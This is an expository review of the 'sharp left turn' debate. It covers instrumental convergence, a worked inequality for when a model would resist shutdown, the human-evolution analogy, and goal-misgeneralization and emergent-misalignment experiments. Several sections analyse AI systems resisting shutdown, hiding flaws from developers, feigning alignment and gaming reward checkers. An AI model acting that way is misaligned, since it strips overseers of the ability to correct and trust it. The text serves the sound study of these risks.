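
None of this would do much harm if a system only ever met situations like those in training, but Byrnes argues that a sufficiently autonomous system would move beyond them. He describes open-ended learning as having three ingredients: the system generates new ideas, selects the better ones, and accumulates them so that later ideas can build on earlier ones. Evolution by natural selection and science both have all three.

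Selection is the most demanding ingredient. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, could use the rules of the game to determine who had won. A system that writes mathematical proofs can submit them to a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. But people built up mathematics for centuries without proof assistants, because they could judge whether an idea made sense and fitted with what they already knew. Byrnes calls this ability discernment and stresses that it improves with practice even when no outside check is available. An AI with good discernment could make progress in fields where nobody can keep supplying correct answers.

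Such a system changes the situation in which it acts. If it invents a new method of persuasion, it has to decide whether using that method would be dishonest, a choice its trainers never presented to it. Its research skills carry over to new problems, because generating, testing and building on ideas works in any orderly world, but its training may contain nothing about the new choice. A wider set of training examples would only postpone the difficulty, since the system would eventually invent options outside that set too.

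The argument therefore depends on the AI's autonomy. While people do the selecting, they see each new idea before anything is built on it, and they can say what they think of the choices it creates. Byrnes thought this fairly described how people used AI models when he wrote in January 2025, but he expected it to end once developers built systems that could run the whole process alone.

Even then, a system might apply its inventiveness only to the problem it was given and leave its own goals unchanged. One pessimistic answer is that a system must examine its own thinking to invent better ways to think, and will eventually examine its goals too. Byrnes was not sure he accepted this. He considered this step neither safe by default nor hopeless, and wanted to know more about the algorithm and its training before judging it.

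### Reasons to resist shutdown

MIRI illustrates instrumental pressure with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to produce paperclips. Even without any dislike of humans, it would seek resources, improve itself and persuade its programmers that it was friendly, because all of these lead to more paperclips. Instrumental convergence is the idea that the same intermediate steps help achieve many different final goals. MIRI combines it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and concludes that an AGI will not automatically be benevolent.

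A simple calculation shows when the pressure would affect behaviour. Let V be the value that a system expects to achieve if it continues to run, and assume that it achieves nothing after a shutdown. Let p be the probability of shutdown if it cooperates, q the probability of shutdown if it resists, and c the cost of resisting. By its own goal, resistance pays if

(p − q) × V > c

Suppose the ticket-closing model expects to close 3,000 tickets in a month, faces a 10% chance of shutdown, and would lose five tickets' worth of time by disabling the shutdown mechanism. If trying to disable it has a 50% chance of getting the model shut down, the left side is −1,200 and the model does better by cooperating. If the model becomes skilled enough to reduce that chance to 2%, the left side is 240 and it does better by resisting, even though its goal is the same. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a system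 may first seriously consider overpowering its developers when it expects to succeed, so tests of weaker systems may never reveal this behaviour.

Whether the same inequality holds depends heavily on the system's goals and training. A system whose only goal is to resolve its current ticket has a very small V. Training might also give it an aversion to interfering with its operators, which would add to the right-hand side. A narrow tool, such as a program that designs computer chips, may make no plans that involve its own survival. Humans pursue many goals at once and mostly do not try to reshape the world around one of them, so capability need not bring single-minded pursuit of a goal.

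Yudkowsky doubts that an added aversion would last. He compares it to taking a system that has mastered arithmetic and training it to say, as an exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on the trained problems, but he expects it to break on unfamiliar ones, because everything else the system has learned about numbers contradicts it. He adds that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent mathematical formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to bring the shutdown about.

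That failure is evidence that the problem is hard, but it does not prove that no such formula exists. The arithmetic comparison also has a weakness, because a wrong sum is wrong whatever anyone wants, while accepting shutdown is a mistake only for a system whose other goals outweigh it. If a system's goals really are a free parameter, they could include deference to its operators. One of Soares's commenters suggested that a system disposed to accept correction might help its operators strengthen that disposition, which would make it stable. Instrumental convergence alone does not rule this out. Yudkowsky also has to show that deference in particular conflicts with general competence, or that training is unlikely to instil lasting deference.

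The gap between capabilities and alignment could exist without instrumental pressure. A helpdesk model with the wrong goal and no interest in its own survival would still close tickets on unrepaired faults once the checker was gone, but the company could find out, switch it off and retrain it. Instrumental pressure threatens that remedy because it gives the model a reason to hide the problem and keep its goal. Halting training successfully therefore depends on people acting while q is still high, before the system can expect its resistance to work.

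## The analogy with human evolution

Soares and Yudkowsky both use human evolution to support their argument. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist says he keeps returning to this example because it is the only known case in which an outer optimisation process produced a general intelligence.

The comparison turns on inclusive genetic fitness. The fitness of a gene variant is the average number of copies that each existing copy leaves in the next generation. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, illustrates it with moths. If moths average 300 offspring and 1% survive to breed, their fitness is 3. A variant for darker wings that raises survival to 1.33% has a fitness of 4. If the two start in equal numbers, the darker variant's share after seven generations is

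4⁷ / (3⁷ + 4⁷) ≈ 88%

Inclusive fitness also counts copies that survive because an animal helped relatives who carry the same gene.

Natural selection favoured fitness and produced humans with drives that served it, such as hunger, sexual desire and attachment to children. None of these was a desire for fitness, and according to *Thou Art Godshatter*, nobody had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century. Humans went on to develop science, factory food and contraception, but those who now understand fitness did not adopt it as their goal. A sweet tooth was useful when people ate apples and were often close to starving, and people still act on it now that chocolate is cheap. The title of *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* summarises the idea.

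People use this history as evidence for two conclusions, and an objection to one does not necessarily apply to the other. The first, about speed, is that an AI's capabilities might rise enormously in a period too short for much further training, as human capabilities did in a period too short for much genetic change. The second, about alignment, is that an AI might become capable without coming to want what its developers trained it for, as humans became capable without coming to want what selection had favoured.

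### Pope's objection

Pope argues that human capabilities jumped for a reason that does not apply to AI. In most animal species, each generation learns a great deal and then dies, and nearly all of its learning dies with it. Only genetic changes reach the next generation. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. Culture let humans pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, Pope estimates, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes:

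1.2 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁵

This comparison crudely treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, but even if it were off by a factor of a hundred, culture would still be a thousand times faster. According to Pope, brains had been improving smoothly, and the jump came when humans stopped losing most of what they learned.

Gradient descent does not lose learning in this way, because every batch of data updates the same weights. To recreate the evolutionary situation, developers would have to train a new network for billions of steps, delete it, slightly change its design and start again. Researchers have tried much milder forms of two-level training. One method used 10 to 40 times more compute in its inner loop, and a later study achieved about the same performance with almost none of that computation.

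Developers train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses far more compute than the last. If every model used four times as much as its predecessor, all earlier models combined would have used only a third as much as the newest one. Even reusing all of their training perfectly would therefore add little compared with what culture added for humans.

Pope concludes that an AI could take a sharp left turn for the same reason as humans only if its developers deliberately built an inner learner whose objective ignored human values, gave it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. He says other car makers can learn practically nothing from its accidents.

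He also rejects the conclusion about alignment, arguing that a person born today has been learning since birth in a world with ice cream and contraception, rather than training in the ancestral environment and then moving to the modern one. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore two training runs on different data, so it is unsurprising that they behave differently. A related point in the discussion of his *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* is that natural selection could not act against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can penalise a model for unwanted behaviour.

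Pope still thinks that AI could progress very fast, and he accepts two ways in which it might:

- AI systems contribute to AI research, and progress bends sharply upwards around the time their contributions exceed those of people.
- AI systems seek out new training data that give them useful skills. A system trying to improve at bioengineering, for example, might gather and analyse biological data much faster than human scientists do.

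He considers the second route riskier because he thinks a model's values come mostly from its data, so a model that keeps revising its own data could drift away from human values. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human jump and to leave developers time for experiments. He also expects the gains to be less general. Humans became broadly capable by building up knowledge in one field after another, and he thinks an AI would likewise need new data for each new field.

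### Whether the human jump is still evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, argues that human history should make the future of AI look more dangerous, because the opposite history would surely have made it look safer. In that opposite history, civilisation would have taken millions of years of steady gains to develop, and people would have consciously pursued genetic fitness.

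Pope answered in terms of Bayes's rule. Let G be the hypothesis that general features of optimisation tend to cause sharp left turns. The human jump changes the odds on G as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(human jump | G) / P(human jump | not G)

Pope reads Soares as putting the probability of a jump near 1 if G is true and near 0 if G is false, which would make human history very strong evidence for G. Pope puts both probabilities near 1, because the wasted learning would have led to a jump either way, so human history leaves the odds of G roughly unchanged.

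How strongly the human case supports G depends a lot on how sure one is of Pope's explanation. Suppose someone gives the explanation a 60% chance of being right, and thinks that if it is wrong, a jump without G had only a 10% chance. The probability of a jump without G is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. If this person began by giving G a 20% chance, the human case raises it to about 28%, a modest increase.

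There is some reason for doubt, because many animals already pass on learning through imitation or teaching, and it would be odd if such a large gain had gone unused for so long. The decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution, in which practices such as using fire spread and improve among many brains at once. Defenders of Pope reply that imitation conveys far less than speech, because it shows what to do but not why it works. Nobody knows the early history of human culture well enough to settle this.

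AI systems may also have a gap after training, since a model without lasting memory loses what it works out in each conversation. This resembles the loss of each lifetime's learning in Pope's account, although nobody has shown that what models lose is nearly as valuable. If it is, developers would at least know when they were about to close the gap by giving models lasting memory.

One reader of Pope's essay asked whether long written chains of reasoning might already meet his three conditions, since a model can do a lot of thinking between weight updates. Another replied that training can reward or penalise the reasoning itself, and that the network keeps what it has learned about human values because it does not start afresh afterwards.

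Mowshowitz also doubts that Pope's two routes differ much from culture. He compares an AI picking training data for its successor to parents deciding what to teach a child. He adds that an AI able to match a human researcher, running faster and in many copies, could speed up research by orders of magnitude. Pope replied that even very fast progress would not be a sharp left turn unless alignment also broke down.

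### Byrnes's designer

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training to support detailed lessons, but he thinks Pope's explanation of human progress is incomplete. Pope concentrates on how humans transmit ideas. Byrnes considers this only part of the first of three ingredients of open-ended learning, and the other two are selecting the better ideas and building on them. Pope sees no great jump ahead for language models because they already absorb ideas in bulk, while Byrnes sees a large one when they gain the other two ingredients.

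He also rejects the suggestion that an AI could learn only as much as its new data allowed. Some scientists make far more progress than others from the same number of measurements, and hundreds of thousands of published papers contain data that nobody has analysed well. If he is right, a developer who judged an AI's progress by counting its new experiments could badly underestimate how much it had learned.

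Byrnes then replaces the analogy with one that he considers closer:

| Human case | Counterpart in the usual analogy | Counterpart in Byrnes's analogy |
|---|---|---|
| What shapes the genome | The training algorithm | The programmers |
| The genome | The network's weights | The training code, including the reward function |
| Learning during a lifetime | What the system learns by itself after training | Training |

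No programmer designed the human genome, so Byrnes imagines one, a demigod called Ev who sets out, 100,000 years ago, to create humans with high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives. She makes pain unpleasant so that they avoid injury, and makes sweetness rewarding when they are hungry so that they eat sugary food. She tests groups of them in the Africa of the time and adjusts the design until they behave well, then leaves and returns in 2025.

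If evolution were a designer checking on modern humans, she would be pleased with much of what she found, since people still like food, sex and their children. Other things would surprise her. Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter in the sky, and others take drugs to change the appetite or attention she gave them. She gave humans a love of novelty and high viewpoints so that they would explore their surroundings, and they now satisfy it indoors with video games. Humans in her test environment didn't explicitly want genetic fitness either, but this mattered little while their drives led to roughly the right behaviour, and it matters much more once people can remake their environment.

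The story avoids several of Pope's objections because Ev deliberately chooses the drives herself, and her surprise doesn't depend on a sudden release of wasted learning. Byrnes expects that she would be even more surprised if she returned after another 100,000 years, since humans keep creating new options. He does not claim that she would be unhappy, because many different purposes could have led her to the same design.

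Her long absence is the story's main weakness as a guide to AI. Developers can watch a system while it runs, examine its internal workings and correct it, and Byrnes accepts that close supervision would make a considerable difference. He is less confident in tests before release, which cannot cover options the system has not yet invented. The story therefore gives a reason to supervise such a system continuously, but it cannot show how often an unexpected goal would be harmful.

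### Whether alignment failed in humans

The analogy assumes that humans departed from what natural selection favoured. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) makes two separate claims. The first is that humans do not optimise for genetic fitness and often trade it off against other things. The second, which he admits is more controversial, is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness the way human values include fitness.

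Soares defends the first claim with thought experiments. In one, someone offers to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that serves the same biological function better, without making the person less attractive to mates. A person who wanted only fitness would accept, but Soares would not. In another, children move from biological bodies to silicon. Their parents might not object, even though the children would no longer carry their genes. On the ancestral savanna, caring about one's children went together with spreading one's genes, but as people gain more options, they can do one without the other. In his second claim, Soares extends this to AI. He argues that a system that optimises hard will seek out extreme outcomes, where a small mismatch between its goals and human values becomes a large one.

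In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell considers humans a great success for alignment. He measures success by the number of copies of the genes that define a species, and humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape. He thinks it doesn't matter that many individuals have no children, because selection always works through individual failures. He argues that if intelligence commonly destroyed the urge to reproduce, archaeologists should have found the remains of clever species that died out for that reason. He grants that nobody would be here to discuss the matter if the human line had failed. The lack of such remains is also weak evidence because humans may be the only species that ever reached this stage.

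The commenter TekhneMakre objected that natural selection does not favour large numbers as such. A gene that makes its carriers breed slightly more will spread through the whole species, even if each copy also makes every member breed slightly less and the species then dies out. Cannell replied that humans score well on any reasonable measure of success. But food, medicine and control over nature help with almost any human aim, and the large human population may be only a by-product. An AI that succeeded in the same sense would be powerful and numerous, but it would not necessarily do what its developers wanted.

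In their later dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), TekhneMakre stopped calling humans misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no goals to be aligned with. He kept a narrower claim of "selection-misalignment", in which a process selects strongly for one thing but creates an agent that pursues another. Cannell said his optimistic analogy would break down if a single AI suddenly took over the world, because it relies on a large population averaging out the odd goals of its members. He compared such a takeover to one medieval person gaining powerful magic. He gave a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by the measure of genetic fitness, and agreed that this meant a high risk of doom.

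Katja Grace (2023), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, argues that selection, broadly understood, favours whatever tends to exist, and that humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and perhaps spreading through many galaxies. Critics replied that natural selection readily favours individuals who are driving their own group to extinction, so it did not select humans for humanity's survival. Another commenter asked whether descendants who replaced their DNA with some other material would count as a success. Yes and no both fit everything that selection has rewarded so far, just as two different goals fitted the helpdesk model's training record.

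Sotala questions whether fitness was ever the target of selection. Someone who breeds moths for light wings is selecting for lightness, and fitness only measures how strongly lightness is selected for. In nature, the favoured traits keep changing. For example, bacteria can benefit from producing a toxin when few others do, then from no longer producing it once all the survivors are immune. Humans were selected to care about their offspring, among other things, and most still do. In one 2022 survey, 78% of people had children or wanted them.

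He also does not think that contraception broke an older link between sex and children. Foragers limited their families by infanticide (in one study of the Ayoreo people of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended this way), and farmers had larger families because their children could work. He infers that an AI trained consistently towards one aim might keep to it better than humans have kept to theirs.

A commenter replied that moths become darker because darker moths survive and reproduce better, so survival and reproduction are closer to being the target than any colour is. The commenter also agreed that human drives have stayed much the same, and said the point was that the same drives now have different effects on fitness. Sotala then accepted a weaker version of the argument, that there is no particular reason to expect trained behaviour to keep serving its original purpose when circumstances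 change enough. He rejected the stronger version, that the behaviour will probably depart from that purpose so far as to become unrecognisable. The commenter thought the weaker version was enough to justify the worry.

### From one case to gradient descent

The human case shows that strong selection for a result need not create a mind that wants that result, but we can infer very little from it about how often this mismatch occurs. Suppose, generously, that natural selection and gradient descent belong to one class of processes, all with the same unknown chance of producing an intelligence that pursues something other than what the process selected for. If every value of that chance was equally likely beforehand, one observed case raises the best estimate to two thirds, but the 95% range still runs from about 16% to 99%.

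The differences between the two processes make even this estimate doubtful. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Yudkowsky and Soares restate the evolutionary argument, and proposes that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals. A breeder has an aim, looks at the animals and can respond to an unwanted trait. Gradient descent also uses far more feedback than natural selection, which depends on little more than how many descendants an organism leaves. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness, so selection could not strengthen a desire for it, whereas a language model has learned much about honesty before developers begin training it to be honest.

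A less reassuring difference is that no ancestral human could work out what natural selection favoured and pretend to want it, whereas a deceptively aligned model could do this with its developers' aims. Human evolution also provides only one run to study, but researchers can train neural networks repeatedly, changing one condition at a time and counting how often the learned goal differs from the intended one.

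## The opposite view, that alignment generalises further

Some researchers think an AI system will learn what people want well before it can achieve most of it. Byrnes illustrates the idea with a person who doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. She already has a preference about something she can't do, and it would guide her if she learned how.

The fullest statement of this view is Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Millidge drew on a paper about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which guessed in passing that a reward model usually generalises better than the policy, the model that produces the answers. He thought this guess was central to the dispute. If a system can judge outcomes reliably in more situations than it can act in, its judgement could guide each new skill as the system acquired it.

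### Millidge's premises

His main premise is that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding one, and he thinks this holds for situations in general. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, and a team may need years to build a website like Instagram, although anyone can quickly see whether it works.

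Millidge finds the same asymmetry in how developers build reward models. Often they add only a small component to a large language model, sometimes a single layer that turns the network's internal summary of an answer into a score:

r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h's are the numbers in the summary, and training sets the w's and b. With a summary of 10,000 numbers, the layer adds about 10,000 weights to a network that may have 100 billion. But the layer works only by drawing on everything the large network has already learned, so its small size is weaker evidence than it looks. It suggests that a capable model needs little extra training to judge answers, but a weak model might judge them badly.

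He also argues that values come early. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people discuss their values, so he expects models to come to understand those values almost automatically during pretraining. Acting coherently over long periods seemed much harder to him, and he cited the struggles of AI agents in 2024 as evidence. That evidence has become dated as agents have improved.

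The argument also assumes that uncertainty does less harm when a system is judging an outcome than when it is trying to achieve one. A system that is unsure whether an outcome would be good can treat it as bad and avoid it, or ask someone. For example, a model asked to approve a new microbe can refuse whenever it is uncertain, but a model trying to build the microbe has to get every step right.

### Knowing what people want and wanting it

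Predicting what people would approve of is a capability, while alignment requires a system to act on that knowledge in the way people want. A good con artist, for example, understands her victims' hopes and fears better than most of their friends do, but uses that knowledge to cheat them. Millidge uses "alignment" more broadly, to include the ability to judge outcomes, so much of his evidence compares one capability with another. His evidence does count against the fear that a powerful AI would be unable to understand human values. But Soares's argument doesn't depend on that fear, since OpenMind's system also gave the right answers to moral dilemmas.

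The examples of the plague and the child have a similar limit. The person already opposes plagues, and the child who rejects a new vegetable is applying her own preferences, which may differ from her parents'. Both examples show that a mind can extend a preference it already has to things it cannot yet do, but not that training will give an AI the preference its developers intended.

Defenders of Millidge reply that training data shape what a model tries to do as well as what it knows, so a model that learns from human moral discussion may also acquire some of the desires expressed in it. Fine-tuning on good examples does change how a model acts, which gives this reply some support. However, human text also teaches a model to write like a swindler, and something has to determine which of the characters it can imitate will guide its actions. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*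 argues that the simplest program to fit alignment training would contain a good description of the world, but probably wouldn't want the nice things that the training data discuss.

Another reply is to build the judge into the system's goals. Millidge thinks that if an agent plans with an explicit model of the world, making it pursue a given measure of value is trivial. A good enough understanding of human values could then serve directly as the agent's goal. But he says he does not fully understand how to instil values in agents that also learn habits from reward without planning. He also leaves open whose values developers should choose.

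### When judging is the harder task

An agent that plans to satisfy a judge puts the judge under pressure. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one bad plan in a hundred, and its errors are independent. That might be good enough for reviewing a single proposal. But if a planner generates 500 bad plans and looks for one that passes, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Millidge accepts that a policy can find such errors if it optimises directly against the reward model without restraint, especially when the policy is more powerful than the reward model. He favours what he calls homeostatic values, which would aim to keep things within an acceptable range instead of maximising a score. The example also shows a weakness in the advice to avoid doubtful outcomes, which doesn't help when the judge is confidently wrong.

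Software can test programs automatically, which should make programming a good field for the optimists, but tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. According to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a learned reward model avoids that limit, but training against it drifts towards outputs that score well without being correct. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that for coding agents, reliable checking has become harder than generating complex solutions. The team found that carefully designed checks could suppress cheating and improve the work, but concluded that no fixed reward function stays effective as the model improves. This conclusion seriously challenges Millidge's main premise, although it concerns whether code works, not whether an outcome is morally good.

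The comparison with mathematics also doesn't hold for every problem. People who say that checking is easier than solving usually have in mind the problems that computer scientists call NP, which are roughly those whose solutions are easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop.

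Someone who delegates work can refuse anything too obscure to check and ask for a clearer version. They can also use AI to help them check. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says people would struggle to find every subtle bug in a code base written by a model, but could much more easily confirm a bug that another model had pointed out. Sceptics note that juries often go wrong even though lawyers on each side point out the flaws in the other's case. Help of this kind is most useful when someone can demonstrate a fault, for example by breaking into the software, and less useful for judging an economic policy whose harm would take thirty years to appear.

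### Preferences that training left undefined

Suppose we ask the person who opposes plagues about a self-spreading vaccine, a harmless modified virus that passes between people and makes them immune. It might save millions of lives, but it is also an engineered infection released on people who never agreed to it. Her opposition to plagues does not settle whether she should support it, and she may need to think for some time before she has an opinion.

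*Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network trained to recognise forks. If the training pictures show forks with three, four and five tines, a fork with two or six may confuse the network, and even people might wonder whether it is a fork. The network still gives an answer, but its training did not ensure that this is the answer its developers wanted. An AI might likewise learn to be helpful and harmless to people, and later notice that humans are a tiny fraction of the beings it could help or harm.

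The post accepts the optimistic thesis only for some people in some situations. It proposes training models on a wider range of decisions, such as whether to help a persuasive user copy the model's weights out of the developer's control. This should reduce the number of cases where the model's behaviour is undefined, but it could backfire. If most of a system's training rewards seeking power and a short final stage teaches it to conclude that it is a humble assistant, a system that reasons well may eventually decide that the conclusion was a mistake.

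### Whether capability gains have undone alignment training

Pope defends the optimistic view from the record of AI research. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability. He expects none of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques, even though the researchers behind the advances weren't trying to keep the techniques working. For example, developers who had worked out human-feedback training under an older rule for dividing compute between network size and data could still use it after a better rule replaced the old one. A design that lets a model look up passages in a database might disrupt some of the settings for that training, but he expects ordinary engineering to fix this.

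He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a network's internal structure, since a new design may need new tools. He worries more about AI systems revising their own training data, but even there he expects that training a model to act in a certain way will mainly make it act similarly in similar circumstances.

Most of the advances on Pope's list made training cheaper or more stable, and critics say that larger advances are the ones that matter. A model that learns to design proteins, for instance, faces choices about patients' safety that training in polite conversation never covered. Pope gives reasons to expect human-feedback training to keep working when developers repeat it on each new model. In Soares's scenario, however, one system becomes much more capable, and its existing good conduct has to survive before developers have a chance to repeat the training. If Pope is right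 that the technique will keep working, halting a run before such a leap becomes more valuable, because developers would have a method that works when they resume.

### Byrnes's reconciliation

Byrnes thinks the two sides imagine different systems. A robust motive to be helpful can guide an AI through many different situations, as the optimists say. The pessimists ask whether the motive would stay robust after long open-ended learning had repeatedly changed the AI's options and the concepts it thinks with. The optimistic thesis therefore fits systems that people supervise closely, and the pessimistic one fits systems that learn by themselves for long periods. He also considers three reasons to be optimistic about systems that learn by themselves.

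If people remained part of the process, they could react to each new option as it arose, but Byrnes expects developers eventually to build systems that make progress without people. He also thinks some plans to have AI do alignment research are circular. He can imagine tools that make researchers 50% more productive, but he thinks a tenfold gain would require the autonomous systems that the research was supposed to make safe.

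**Good motives might survive autonomous learning.** Byrnes is undecided about whether an AI would use its inventiveness only on the problems people assign. Even if it did, he thinks that solving those problems would not be enough to secure a good future. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses even though, in his view, the risks of the research far exceed its benefits, and an obedient AI would not stop them. An AI that tried to talk officials out of it would have to judge for itself what to persuade them of, because it could not rely on the preferences that caused the problem. The case for optimism relies on the AI having learned people's preferences, so it does not cover an AI that has to question them.

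**Developers might do better than Ev.** They can supervise a system more closely than Ev supervised her humans, and they can try to make a chosen concept its explicit goal, which she never did with genetic fitness. They can also use court judgments, moral philosophy and personal stories to teach it far more about human values than a few innate drives could convey. Byrnes takes this possibility seriously but leans pessimistic. The goal would have to hold through repeated changes in the system's understanding, and he knows of no precedent for locking in a learned concept in this way.

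He also mentions an option he calls a cop-out: developers could give an AI social and moral drives like those of humans and accept whatever it came to want after learning and reflection, much as people entrust the future to their children. He does not think current training produces such a system by default.

### Where the two theses predict different results

Good behaviour from a closely supervised chatbot is consistent with both views, so researchers would learn more from tests in which a system becomes more skilled or independent without further alignment training.

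| Test | If alignment generalises further | If capabilities generalise further |
|---|---|---|
| Teach a model a new skill, such as designing proteins | It avoids harmful uses as soon as it has the skill | It uses the skill well but mishandles some of the new choices |
| Ask a model to judge an act, then give it the chance to perform it | It acts on its judgement | It sometimes judges correctly and does the opposite |
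| Combine alignment techniques with larger and larger advances in capability | The techniques need only ordinary repairs | The damage grows with the size of the advance |
| Let a model with a lasting memory work alone for longer and longer | Its conduct stays about the same | Its conduct worsens while its skill holds up or grows |

The second test distinguishes a model that holds a value from one that only knows it, which a questionnaire about ethics cannot do. Pope proposes a version of the third test, which he calls very important. He would pick an alignment technique and a capability technique at random and measure whether the capability technique weakens the alignment technique. The last test bears most directly on Byrnes's reconciliation, but the model has to believe that it is working alone, because a model that expects someone to review its work may behave as it does under supervision.

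## Evidence from trained models

Experiments on trained models usually change either the situation or a small part of the training, then check which skills and behaviours carry over. They show how goals and behaviour generalise at current capability levels, and whether the individual steps in Soares's argument happen at all.

### Game agents that kept their skill but not the goal

Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent trained to play a game called CoinRun. The agent started at the left of a level full of enemies and obstacles, and its only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which in training was beside the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it.

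An agent that runs to the right will pick up some coins by accident, so the result needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, compared a standard agent with one that ignored the coin. The agent that ignored the coin still got it 55.5% of the time, and the standard agent did only 3.63 percentage points better. That lead may have come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The original study's figures differ because it used a different baseline, but in both studies the standard agent had learned little about coins.

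A small change in the training levels corrected most of the fault. When Langosco's team placed the coin randomly in just 2% of them, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Suppose an agent that only runs right always finishes the level, and picks up a randomly placed coin 55.5% of the time. With 2% of the levels changed, it would still get the coin in

0.98 + 0.02 × 0.555 ≈ 99.1%

of them. On these assumptions, a difference of less than one percentage point in reward was enough to steer training towards the intended goal. Shah and colleagues, who replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that the agent did not even need to see coins everywhere. After training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, it could find them anywhere.

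Langosco's team trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to that corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese somewhere in a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer reliably in the corner itself. In another maze, the team trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

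A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent pursued keys as a goal in themselves, going out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless.

One agent could contain two different wrong goals. The training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest estimates to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through it all 114 times it got that far. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have wrongly expected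 it to stop at the wall.

Langosco's team also used a small grid world to distinguish goal failures from lack of skill, by calculating the probability that each path came from a goal-seeking agent. The probability was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably went to the wrong square and 0.07 for one that got stuck. The method is hard to extend beyond toy problems because the calculation quickly becomes unworkable as environments grow.

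In these experiments, the agents' skill generalised further than the intended goal. The reward was correct, because the designers wanted the agents to collect coins and rewarded them for it, but the training levels could not distinguish pursuing coins from running right. The agents had not become more capable, so the experiments do not resemble a sharp left turn. The remedy worked because the researchers knew which feature to randomise, and developers cannot do this for a feature that nobody has noticed.

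### Narrow misconduct that spreads

Researchers can train a language model to misbehave in one narrow way and then look for effects elsewhere. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on tasks unrelated to programming. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task is called emergent misalignment. That study and related ones have found effects including harmful advice, deception and sabotage of safety research, according to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026).

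Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores fell by 0.35 and 0.30 on two medical tests, as intended. They also fell on three tests that were not about health: by 0.36 on a general test of misalignment, by 0.46 on a set of questions about alignment, and by 0.27 on a test of compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models.

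One explanation, which Marks and colleagues (2026) call the persona selection model, is that a pretrained model can play many characters and later training selects among them. Wang and colleagues (2025) found directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to toxic or adversarial characters. Pushing the activity along these directions made misconduct more likely in a wide range of tasks. Dupré la Tour (2025) found that training on bad advice had suppressed features associated with giving advice like a helpful assistant, and that reactivating them could restore good behaviour.

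An idealised calculation shows why a narrow set of examples could have such a wide effect. Suppose the odds are 1 to 1,000 that a model will play a careless adviser and not a conscientious one, and each bad answer in the new training data is twice as probable from the careless adviser. If training updates these odds by Bayes's rule, ten bad answers bring them to

(1 / 1,000) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 1

or about even, and twenty bring them to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of carelessness. The careless adviser also writes careless code, so training on medical answers changes the model's programming as well.

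By the same reasoning, bad examples should do less harm if they are openly requested in the prompt, because a conscientious assistant might comply with such a request too. Wichers and colleagues (2025) tested such a method, inoculation prompting, and found that models instructed to misbehave during training were less likely to misbehave later, when the instructions were gone. This supports the idea that models generalise from what an example implies about character, rather than simply copying it.

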